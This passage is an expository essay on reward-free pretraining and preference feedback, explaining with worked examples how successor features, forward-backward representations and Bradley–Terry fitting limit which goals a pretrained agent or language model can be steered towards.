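# Can preference feedback specify goals that a pretrained representation cannot express?

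## Reward-free pretraining, preference feedback and four ways a goal can be out of reach

Preference feedback guides an AI system through comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two behaviours or answers. Developers often introduce it after reward-free pretraining, which is training on data or experience that carries no signal about which outcomes anyone wants. Pretraining settles much of what the system can distinguish and do. If preference feedback only selects among what the system learned in pretraining, some goals may stay out of reach however many comparisons people make.

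Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controllable joints, by letting it move about in a simulator with no reward for any particular task. Recordings of human motion kept its movements human-like, and penalties discouraged movements that could damage the hardware. After training, an operator can ask for a behaviour by supplying a reward formula, a target pose or a motion to copy. Suppose an operator has none of these. She wants the robot to cross a room quietly, but she can only watch two short clips at a time and say which she prefers. Can enough of these comparisons get the robot to do what she wants?

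In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a representation for simulated bodies and robot arms on unlabelled movement data, then used preferences between pairs of clips to specify the goal. Earlier work had no pretraining stage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips one to two seconds long and trained a neural network on their choices while the agent was still learning to move. The reward that the network could learn was therefore not limited by a pretrained representation.

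### States, rewards and features

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. The state is the situation at one moment, here the room temperature. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, such as turning the heater on below 70°F. The reward is a number that says how good a state is: 1 within two degrees of the target and 0 elsewhere. The discounted return adds up the rewards over time and shrinks later ones by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

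$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that spends three steps warming the room and then holds the temperature has a return of $0.9^3 + 0.9^4 + \dots = 7.29$, out of a possible 10.

The occupancy measure is the discounted time a policy spends in each state. For this thermostat, it is 7.29 inside the comfortable band and 2.71 outside. Multiplying each figure by the reward there and adding the results gives the return again. The occupancy measure does not depend on what people think of the policy, so anyone who knows it can score the same policy under a new reward by repeating this calculation. Much of reward-free pretraining for control relies on this.

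A real robot has far too many states to list, so the learner works with a feature map $\phi$, a function that turns a state into a list of numbers. It then builds rewards as weighted sums of those numbers:

$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)^\top z$$

The weights $z$ form the task vector, and the span is the set of rewards that some choice of weights can produce. Suppose the thermostat's features are the temperature $T$ and the constant 1. Every reward in the span is then a straight line in $T$ that rises, falls or stays flat, so no weights give a reward that peaks at 70°F. If a designer adds $T^2$ as a third feature, the span also includes $-(T-70)^2 = -T^2 + 140T - 4900$, which peaks at 70°F.

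### From comparisons to a reward

A comparison contains no number, so the learner needs an assumption that links choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance of preferring clip A to clip B a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ is the reward summed over clip A. If clip A scores 3 and clip B scores 2, the person picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins.

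Fitting the model means finding the reward under which the recorded choices are most probable. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even on easy pairs. This lowers the 73% above to about 71%.

A pretrained feature map leaves far fewer unknowns to fit. A clip's reward is the task vector multiplied by the clip's summed features, so only the task vector's weights have to be learned, typically a few hundred according to Yang and colleagues. The problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. This saves a lot when human judgements are expensive. But the search always returns a reward within the span of the features, even if the reward the person had in mind lies outside it.

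### Control agents and language models

Two families of system are pretrained and then steered. In control, the pretrained system is a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines this as an agent that trains on reward-free data from one fixed environment and can then output approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards, with no further learning or planning. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method. The algorithm draws random task vectors, uses each one to weight a set of features, and treats the weighted sum as a reward. It trains a single policy that takes the task vector as an input. It also learns long-run predictions, often successor features, which are the expected discounted sum of future features under a policy.

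Because this training does use random rewards, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call such methods "pseudo reward-free" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. But those rewards contain no information about what people want, so the training is still reward-free in the sense that matters here. A user steers the trained agent by supplying a task vector. She can find this vector by ordinary regression if she can assign rewards to a sample of states, or by the Bradley–Terry fit if she can only compare clips.

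A language model starts as a base model, pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Lambert describes how the reinforcement learning problem becomes simpler when people train such a model on preferences. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action. Nothing follows the answer, so there are no future rewards to discount. A learned reward model replaces the environment's reward. It is commonly a language model with a small linear layer that turns its last internal state into a single score. That score is again a weighted sum of features, but developers normally train the rest of the reward model as well, so the features can change to fit the preference comparisons.

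Developers then fine-tune the language model towards answers that score well. The model has no task vector to set, although a prompt serves a similar purpose. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, it mainly selects a style or format for what the model already learned in pretraining.

### How much of the model may change

Whether a goal is out of reach depends on what the developers allow themselves to change.

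| Intervention | Control agent | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen search | Choose a task vector | Choose a prompt, or draw several answers and keep the best |
| Light adaptation | Train a small correction from a few attempts at the task | Train a few added weights, or train all of them with a penalty for leaving the base model |
| Full retraining | Update features and policy on new experience | Update all weights on large new datasets |

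Frozen search leaves every pretrained weight unchanged. Di Ventura and colleagues observe that such a search "only selects among represented behaviors". Fine-tuning differs because it draws on extra data, and planning differs because it uses a world model to compose new behaviour. Frozen search can still be slow or resource-intensive. Li and colleagues also let their robot try out task vectors in the simulator and keep improving the better ones, which uses new experience but does not change the networks.

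Light adaptation covers a stretch of the scale. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) starts from the policy that a pretrained agent offers for a task and improves it with a few attempts, using the agent's task-vector space and its pretrained value estimates. Tu and colleagues describe one method of this type, ReLA, which trains a small extra network to correct the value estimates while the policy itself responds only to a changed task vector. For language models the standard device is a penalty:

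$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, which in practice is often one that already follows instructions. A large $\beta$ keeps these probabilities close to the original ones, and a small one lets them move further to increase reward. An adaptation can be light because few weights change or because behaviour changes little. One doesn't imply the other, since training with the KL penalty may change every weight, and changing a few well-chosen weights may alter behaviour a good deal.

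The full version of the method by Yang and colleagues falls between light adaptation and full retraining. It updates the features, the policy and the task vector together, but it reuses the old movement data and adds only new comparisons. Large language-model recipes go further. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an openly documented one, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs. With that much new data, the pretrained representation is just a starting point, and whether the model can express a goal depends largely on how much data and compute are available. A claim that some goal is impossible is therefore informative only if it specifies the intervention.

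### Four senses of "out of reach"

The operator who wants a quiet robot may give comparisons that fail for any of at least four reasons, and these may all look the same to her.

The first is an unrepresented reward, meaning that the reward she intends is not a weighted sum of the features. For example, the features might record body position and speed, but no weighted sum of them would measure the noise of a footstep. Tu and colleagues note that real tasks often have rewards outside the span of the features. The goal then cannot be expressed, but the robot can sometimes still behave as intended. If some reward inside the span happens to favour the same movements, the robot will walk quietly even though its reward has nothing to do with noise.

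A missing behaviour is a separate problem. The features may register noise, but if the robot never learned to land softly, no task vector will make the pretrained policy do so. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect this in complex, unstable bodies, where undirected exploration seldom finds useful movements and the resulting policies may suit people's tasks poorly. Di Ventura and colleagues give the two problems separate error terms. One measures the gap between the true reward and the best weighted sum of features, and another arises when the set of policies searched lacks the right one.

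The system can also produce some behaviours so rarely that people are unlikely to see them in a comparison. Say the robot tiptoes in one clip out of a million. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 pairs in their main comparisons, which would contain at most 4,000 clips. If those were independent samples of the robot's behaviour, the chance that at least one showed tiptoeing would be about 0.4%. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the same problem in language models in terms of coverage, the probability that a pretrained model gives to good responses. Drawing $N$ answers and keeping the best doesn't help if good answers turn up far less often than once in $N$. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where training rarely samples an unlikely chain of reasoning and so has almost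 no success to reinforce.

A standard language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so hardly any behaviour is strictly missing, and the line between missing and rare is blurred. A more useful concept is accessible support, the behaviours that a model can produce with a realistic amount of sampling and training.

In the last sense, the goal is expressible but the comparison set is ambiguous, because it fits another goal equally well. If every quiet clip the operator saw was also slow, "move slowly" explains her choices as well as "move quietly" does. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a known case from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right and an agent can confuse running right with getting the coin. That example comes from learning with rewards, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons.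 *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studies the problem in preference learning, using a simulated arm whose true reward depends on its distance from a target and the effort it spends. The learner also sees joint angles and speeds, which may correlate with the preference labels without causing them.

A level with the coin on the left would settle the CoinRun case, but no amount of data resolves some other ambiguities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its comparisons would be enough to recover a reward that produces the same behaviour as the true one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that comparisons cannot distinguish two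 rewards that induce the same preferences over all trajectories, and that this does no harm if both lead to the same outcome. Whether they do depends on the task. For example, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, the constant is harmless because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. But if a trial stops when the robot falls over, a large enough negative constant makes falling over early the best policy.

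These failures need different remedies. An unrepresented reward requires new features, and a missing behaviour requires new practice. More samples or a demonstration can reveal a rare behaviour. Ambiguity requires better-chosen comparisons, not just more of the same kind. The operator's difficulty is telling which failure has occurred. Suppose she wants her robot to walk quietly, but it ends up walking slowly and noisily. She could compare a quick, quiet clip with a slow, loud one. If noise is among the features, her preference for the first clip counts against slowness, and the fitted reward can shift towards quietness. If noise is not among the features, the fitted reward may well stop favouring slowness, but it can't represent quietness, and more pairs like this one won't add the missing feature.

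## Successor features and the assumption that rewards are linear

Developers accept that a pretrained agent can represent only some rewards because this restriction lets the agent adapt to a new reward with little extra training. An agent normally needs fresh training for each new reward, since it has to learn how much reward each action leads to later. If every reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the agent can do most of that learning before anyone has chosen a reward.

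### Why linear rewards give linear values

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this idea. It starts from the Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2) + \dots\right], \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a$$

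Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \phi(s)^\top w$. Substituting this into each term gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_0)^\top w + \gamma\, \phi(s_1)^\top w + \gamma^2 \phi(s_2)^\top w + \dots\right]$$

The weights $w$ are the same in every term and don't depend on where the agent goes, so they can come outside the expectation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]^\top w = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$$

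The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ holds the successor features, with one entry for each feature. The environment and the policy determine $\psi$, and the goal enters only through $w$.

If the thermostat has one feature that is 1 inside the comfortable band and another that is 1 outside it, its successor features are the two occupancy figures from earlier, (7.29, 2.71). A user who values each comfortable step at 1 and each uncomfortable step at −0.5 has weights (1, −0.5), so the return is about 5.94.

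An agent can learn $\psi$ without any reward, because successor features obey the same kind of recursion as ordinary values:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\psi^\pi(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The features take the place of the reward, so standard algorithms for estimating values apply.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the linear form is not restrictive in itself, since a designer who knew the reward could make it one of the features and recover it exactly. It becomes restrictive when the designer has to fix the features before knowing the reward, as in reward-free pretraining.

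One $\psi$ can score its own policy under every $w$, but the best policy usually changes with $w$. Barreto and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a library of policies, each trained on an earlier task. In each state of a new task, the agent uses the new weights to score every action under each policy, then takes the action with the highest score. If the value estimates are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, though it may not be the best possible.

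### One network for all task vectors

Universal successor features replace the library with a single network. As Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe the method, the network takes a task vector $z$ as an extra input and predicts $\psi(s,a,z)$, the successor features of the policy

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\, \psi(s,a,z)^\top z$$

This definition is circular because $\psi$ predicts the results of a policy that depends on $\psi$. Training tries to make the two consistent. At each step, the algorithm takes a recorded transition, draws a random $z$, and adjusts the network to bring its prediction before the transition closer to the sum of the features the agent encountered and the discounted prediction after the transition. If the actions are continuous, as with a robot's joints, a second network learns to approximate the best action.

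After training, a user specifies a reward $r$ by a formula or by its values at a sample of states. Least squares then finds the task vector whose weighted sum of features comes closest to those values:

$$z_r = \arg\min_z\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[\left(r(s) - \phi(s)^\top z\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\phi\phi^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\phi\, r\right]$$

The distribution $\rho$ describes how often each state occurs in the training data. The last factor measures how strongly each feature goes together with the reward, and the inverse matrix corrects for overlap between features. The agent then follows the policy $\pi_{z_r}$. Touati and colleagues used 10,000 reward samples to estimate $z_r$ in most of their experiments, which is easy when a program computes the rewards but unrealistic when a person has to supply each one.

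### Forward-backward representations

With universal successor features, the designer still has to find good features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed a method that learns them in the same training process. It begins with the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$, the discounted time an agent will spend in state $s'$ if it starts in $s$ with action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. This is the occupancy measure for a given starting state and action, so summing rewards weighted by it gives the Q-function of $\pi$ for any reward, linear or not.

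A table of $M$ would be far too large for most environments, so the method approximates it with two networks that each output $d$ numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent will go from here, and the backward network $B$ summarises how an agent gets to $s'$. Putting the product into the formula for the Q-function gives

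$$Q(s,a) \approx \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)B(s)\right]$$

The task vector is therefore an average of $B$ over the training states, weighted by reward. If only one state has a reward, the task vector is $B$ at that state, up to a scale factor. Users can also combine task vectors. Touati and Ollivier subtracted a multiple of the vectors for forbidden positions from the vector for a target. Without having trained on that combination, their agents reached the target and avoided the forbidden positions in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman.

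The forward-backward method starts differently but is close to universal successor features. Touati and colleagues show that, when the approximation is exact, $F$ gives the successor features of a rescaled version of $B$. The formula for $z_r$ gives the weights of the least-squares fit of the reward to those rescaled features. The main difference is that the forward-backward method learns both the features and the predictions from one training criterion.

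### The guarantee inside the span and the bound outside it

Suppose the intended reward lies in the span of the features, so $r = \phi^\top w$ for some weights $w$, and training has been perfect. If the features are linearly independent, least squares returns exactly $w$. The product $\psi(s,a,w)^\top w$ is then the true Q-function of the policy $\pi_w$, which by definition takes the action that maximizes this product in every state. No change of action at any state would improve the policy, so it is optimal by a basic theorem of dynamic programming. One round of pretraining thus yields an optimal policy for every reward in the span.

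For a reward outside the span, the agent optimises the fitted reward $\hat r = \phi^\top z$ instead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between $r$ and $\hat r$ in any state. Over a whole run, the two rewards can give the same policy returns that differ by at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Write $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is optimal under $\hat r$ and $\pi^*$ for the one that is optimal under $r$. Then

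$$J_r(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; J_{\hat r}(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; J_r(\pi^*) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The outer steps switch between the two rewards, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. So the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A theorem by Barreto and colleagues about their policy library contains the same expression, but there $\varepsilon$ is the error in the value estimates. A later extension of their framework, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), also gives performance guarantees for tasks outside the span.

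No smaller bound would hold in general. For example, an agent whose only feature is the constant 1 might choose between two rooms, one with a reward of $2\varepsilon$ per step and the other with a reward of 0. With equal data from both rooms, the fitted reward is $\varepsilon$ in each, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If it stays in the room with no reward, it loses $2\varepsilon$ at every step.

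However, the bound is often too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound adds nothing once $\varepsilon$ reaches one half. This is common with goals such as "be at this spot", where the reward is 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. Least squares can keep the average squared error low by predicting a reward near 0 in every state, including the goal state, where the error is then close to 1.

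### Do forward-backward representations cover every reward?

Touati and Ollivier's main theorem shows that one representation can serve every bounded reward if $F$ and $B$ reproduce the successor measure exactly. They prove that this is possible in a finite environment when $d$ is at least the number of states times the number of actions. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves, that means 400 numbers, which is enough to list the reward of every state and action separately.

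Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, prove that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as the environment has states. The successor measure, written as a matrix, has full rank, so none of its rows is a linear combination of the others. A product of two matrices with inner dimension $d$ has rank at most $d$. A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so an exact representation would need infinitely many dimensions, and no neural network with a finite-dimensional output could provide one, however large the network.

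With a finite $d$, the task vector loses information about the reward. Touati and Ollivier note that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Touati and colleagues conclude that the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards in the span of $B$, a $d$-dimensional family. Universal successor features have the same limit. The practical advantage of the forward-backward method is that a developer can raise $d$ without thinking of more features.

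Zheng and colleagues also show that when $d$ is too small, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. This result is of limited concern because it relies on rewards of unlimited size. If a reward is uncorrelated with $B$, multiplying it by a thousand leaves the task vector at zero while the true values grow a thousandfold.

An agent with $d$ features can also do more than $d$ things. Touati and colleagues give the example of a ring of states, which we can picture as a clock face with twelve positions. The agent can step one position either way or stay put. Its two features are the cosine and sine of its angle on the dial. Suppose the reward is 1 at three o'clock and 0 elsewhere. With equal data from all positions, the fitted reward is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between the agent and three o'clock. At the goal it is 1/6 instead of 1, so $\varepsilon$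 is 5/6 and the bound is useless. But the fitted reward peaks at three o'clock and decreases on both sides, so the agent takes the shortest route there and stays. Two features are enough to reach any of the twelve positions optimally, although none of the twelve rewards lies in their span.

Other goals on the same clock cannot be expressed at all. If a user would be happy with either three o'clock or nine o'clock, the two contributions to the task vector point in opposite directions and cancel, leaving a zero vector that gives the agent no instruction.

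In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, about 100 dimensions were enough for an agent to navigate Ms. Pacman from screen pixels alone. In a small maze, an agent with 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal because the low-dimensional model had blurred the reward across neighbouring squares. With 75 dimensions, the reward was much less blurred.

All of this assumes that training succeeds, which Zheng and colleagues give reasons to doubt. The forward network must predict the behaviour of a policy that changes whenever the network does, so the usual proof that repeated updates converge does not apply. To test whether the method converges anyway, they trained it on an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answer. After 100,000 steps, its predictions and policies still had clear errors.

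Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each task vector. In the three-state environment, its errors, measured against its own simpler target, fell below one in ten million. Across ten benchmark domains, it performed 24% better than the original on average without any task-specific training. The score on a four-legged robot rose from 246 to 645, but the score on a two-legged walker fell from 400 to 379. One-step FB can fall short of the best policy when reaching it would take several rounds of improvement. So even a reward inside the span can lead to a poor policy for reasons unrelated to how the user specified the reward.

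### Which rewards the features preserve

A designer who cannot represent every reward chooses which ones to give up by choosing the features. Touati and colleagues tested ten sources of features for universal successor features, along with the forward-backward method, on 13 tasks in a maze and with three simulated bodies. They compared each agent with one trained on the same data with the true reward. The forward-backward method reached 81% of that agent's performance on average. The best of the ten feature sources, Laplacian eigenfunctions, reached 74%. These functions change as slowly as possible along the agent's paths, and on the clock face the main ones are the sine and cosine.

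Several of the remaining methods failed in the maze because they learn features by compressing the state or predicting what comes next. The state in the maze is just the agent's position $(x, y)$, which is already a complete description, so these methods had little to add. But a weighted sum $ax + by$ always peaks at an edge of the maze, so no choice of weights can make the agent stop at a point in the middle. A reward that is linear in the features can therefore fail to express a goal even when the features contain all the information in the state.

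Touati and Ollivier expect the forward-backward method, when $d$ is small, to capture rewards that vary smoothly over long distances and to lose local detail, as it did in their maze. A designer who knows more about the likely goals can change this bias. In Ms. Pacman, they gave $B$ only the agent's position as input, while $F$ still received the whole screen. All of the dimensions then serve rewards that depend on position, whatever their shape, but the representation can't express a reward based on anything else on the screen.

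Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, asks which features give the best average performance when future tasks are unknown. He considers three kinds of random reward: an independent random value at every state and action, a single random goal, and a random scattering of positive and negative rewards. The same features are best for all three. Roughly, they are the rewards for which the choice of action matters most, compared with what a reference policy would do on average.

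How far ahead the agent looks determines which rewards those are. For a far-sighted agent in a deterministic environment, they are rewards with broad, long-range variation, while for an agent that considers only the next moment, they differ sharply between the actions available in one place. The far-sighted agent's rewards resemble Laplacian eigenfunctions, which may explain why the eigenfunctions do well in experiments. The two sets coincide if the reference policy's movements look the same forwards and backwards in time, but this is never true of a body with momentum, because it would have to reverse its velocity in a single step.

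Ollivier also proves a negative result relevant to the error bound. For independent random rewards and for random goals, the average squared error of the fitted reward depends only on the number of independent features, not on which ones they are. Ollivier states this for the Bellman gap, the mismatch between successive value estimates, which equals the reward error in this set-up. Two sets of 50 independent features would therefore have the same average error, yet one could lead to much better behaviour than the other. This makes reward error a poor guide to how good a feature set is. These results hold only for policies that stay close to the reference policy, and the paper offers no algorithm for learning the best features.

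A companion paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), examines whether projecting a reward onto the features is sensible. Many rewards map to the same short task vector $z$, so an agent that receives $z$ cannot tell which of them the user has in mind. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, the agent does best on average by optimising the mean of these rewards, weighted by how likely each one is.

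Under a "white noise" prior, which treats the reward at each state as an independent random draw, that mean is exactly $\phi^\top z$, so least squares followed by the matching policy is the best possible use of the task vector. Under other priors it may not be. Suppose the agent knows that every user wants to reach a single state, and that the features give each state a different vector. The task vector then identifies the goal, so the agent should treat it as a label instead of a set of weights and go straight to that state, even if the fitted reward peaks somewhere else.

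The prior over rewards also affects which features are worth having. Ollivier considers an agent that has one feature and can jump to any state. With white noise rewards, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states, so the agent compares the rewards at those two states, goes to the better one and ignores the rest. This is optimal on average under the prior, but hardly what a user would want, and Ollivier suggests training on a mixture of priors. Another remedy is to compute the task vector in two stages, with the second set of features depending on the result of the first. According to work that Ollivier cites, two stages are enough in principle to encode any reward.

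### Four rooms

A small example shows how least squares can fail even when a good policy is available. An agent picks one of four rooms and stays there forever. It has two features, and the user wants it in room A or room B.

| Room | Features | Intended reward | Fitted reward, weights (1/3, 1/3) | Reward under weights (1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
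| C | (1, 1) | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No weights can express the intended reward. Room A requires the first weight to be 1 and room B requires the second to be 1, but then room C would score 2 instead of 0.

With equal data from each room, least squares solves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ z_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_1 = z_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

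The matrix is the sum of the feature products over the four rooms, and the right-hand side is the sum of each feature times the reward. Each feature is present in one good room and one bad room, so each gets a modest positive weight. Room C scores highest because it has both features. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its successor features are (10, 10), and the agent expects a return of 6.67 there. The agent actually earns 0 in room C and would have earned 10 in room A or B.

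The task vector (1, −1) sends the same agent to room A, which is optimal. An agent can therefore have a behaviour that satisfies a reward even when its features cannot express that reward. The vector (1, −1) fits the reward worse than the least-squares vector does. Its largest error is 2, compared with 2/3 for least squares, and its total squared error is 4, compared with 4/3. The error bound doesn't help to choose between them. It allows a loss of 13.3 for least squares, which is more than the 10 at stake, and a loss of 40 for (1, −1), whose actual loss is zero. Other weights would not make the bound useful, because none bring the largest error below 2/3.

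Better task vectors are also common. The agent goes to room A whenever the first weight is positive and the second negative, and to room B when the signs are reversed. Half of all possible directions for the task vector therefore lead to a good room, but least squares gives a vector in the other half.

Ollivier's analysis explains why the method still makes sense on average. A second user might value room C at 4/3, rooms A and B at −1/3 each, and room D at 0. Least squares also gives this user the vector (1/3, 1/3), but room C is the right choice for them. The agent receives the same two numbers from both users, so it cannot satisfy both. The average of the two users' rewards equals the fitted reward in the table.

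The result also depends on how often each room appears in the data. If room B appears only a quarter as often as each of the other rooms, the fitted weights become (2/3, −1/3) and the agent goes to room A. This is the right choice, but the agent makes it because it has seen less of room B, which the user likes. Adding more data from room C instead would not help, because it would shrink both weights equally and room C would still score highest. For a reward inside the span, the proportions wouldn't matter as long as the data covered enough different states to determine the weights.

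A user who can measure the reward the agent earns could skip the regression, try several task vectors and keep the best, as Li and colleagues did with their robot in simulation. A user who can only compare rooms has no reward values to regress on and must find a vector another way. A designer can instead add a feature, but not every addition helps. A constant feature would make the fitted reward 1/2 in every room, leaving the agent with no preference. Adding the product of the two existing features, which represents having both properties at once, allows the weights (1, 1, −2) to reproduce the intended reward exactly.

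## What comparisons select when no available reward fits

Yang and colleagues showed that one can infer a task vector from a person's choices between clips without a separate reward model. Enough varied comparisons will identify the person's goal if it lies in the span of the features. Otherwise, the resulting task vector depends on which pairs the person judged.

### From comparisons to a task vector

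Yang and colleagues start from a forward-backward agent and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of its backward features, $r(s) = B(s)^\top w$. The usual formula for the task vector then becomes

$$z = \mathbb{E}\left[B(s)\,r(s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[B(s)B(s)^\top\right] w = Hw$$

The matrix $H$ stays constant after pretraining. If it has an inverse, every set of weights $w$ corresponds to exactly one task vector, and $w = H^{-1}z$. Now let $\bar B(\sigma)$ be the average of $B$ over a clip $\sigma$. Putting the clip's average reward, $\bar B(\sigma)^\top H^{-1} z$, into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

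$$L(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{-\left(\bar B(\sigma^+) - \bar B(\sigma^-)\right)^\top H^{-1} z}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma^+$ is the clip the person chose and $\sigma^-$ the one she rejected. The reward has dropped out, and $z$ is the only unknown. The exponent is linear in $z$, and $\log(1+e^{-u})$ is a convex function of $u$, so the whole loss is convex in $z$.

Yang and colleagues give two conditions for this result. The reward must be realisable, meaning that some weights reproduce it exactly. The features must be orthonormal, meaning that they are uncorrelated and equally scaled over the training data, which makes $H$ the identity matrix. The task vector then equals the weights, and the search is for a direction that points towards the chosen clips and away from the rejected ones. Realisability matters much more than orthonormality, which is mostly a convenience because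 the derivation works with any invertible $H$.

To test it, they regressed the true rewards of their benchmark tasks on the frozen features, using 10,000 recorded transitions, and found very small average squared errors. The error was smallest in a goal-reaching maze, but the reward there is zero almost everywhere, so a small average error is easy to achieve. For $H$, they checked four tasks with a simulated walker and found every eigenvalue above 0.0001. That makes $H$ invertible but falls well short of showing orthonormality.

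The loss used in practice also differs slightly from the derived one. It compares $z$ with each clip by cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. An average of backward vectors is shorter when the clip passes through varied states, and cosine similarity discards that difference.

They also prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal if pretraining went well and the comparisons are numerous and varied enough. The proof assumes the true reward is linear in the features, so the error bound has no term for a reward outside their span.

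### Clips with the same features

A clip affects the loss only through its features. If two clips of equal length have the same summed features, the model gives each a probability of 1/2 of being preferred, whatever the task vector. Suppose a robot's features don't register noise, and its operator compares a loud clip with a quiet one that otherwise matches it. However many times she chooses the quiet clip, each answer adds $\log 2$ to the loss of every task vector, so her answers don't change how the task vectors rank.

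Better features would separate the two clips, but they would not necessarily make the comparisons consistent with a reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. Pooled over many people, answer 1 beats answer 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each two thirds of the time. If the features are the same for answers 1 and 3, the model must give that pair even odds. If the features distinguish all three answers, the model can score them separately, but no scores can put 1 above 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1.

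Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the loss accordingly:

$$L(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, p_r)\right]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the rate at which people prefer one answer to another, $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average of that rate over all pairs with the same features, and $p_r$ is the rate the reward predicts. The first term measures how much preference rates differ among pairs with the same features, and the second measures disagreement that no single reward can reproduce.

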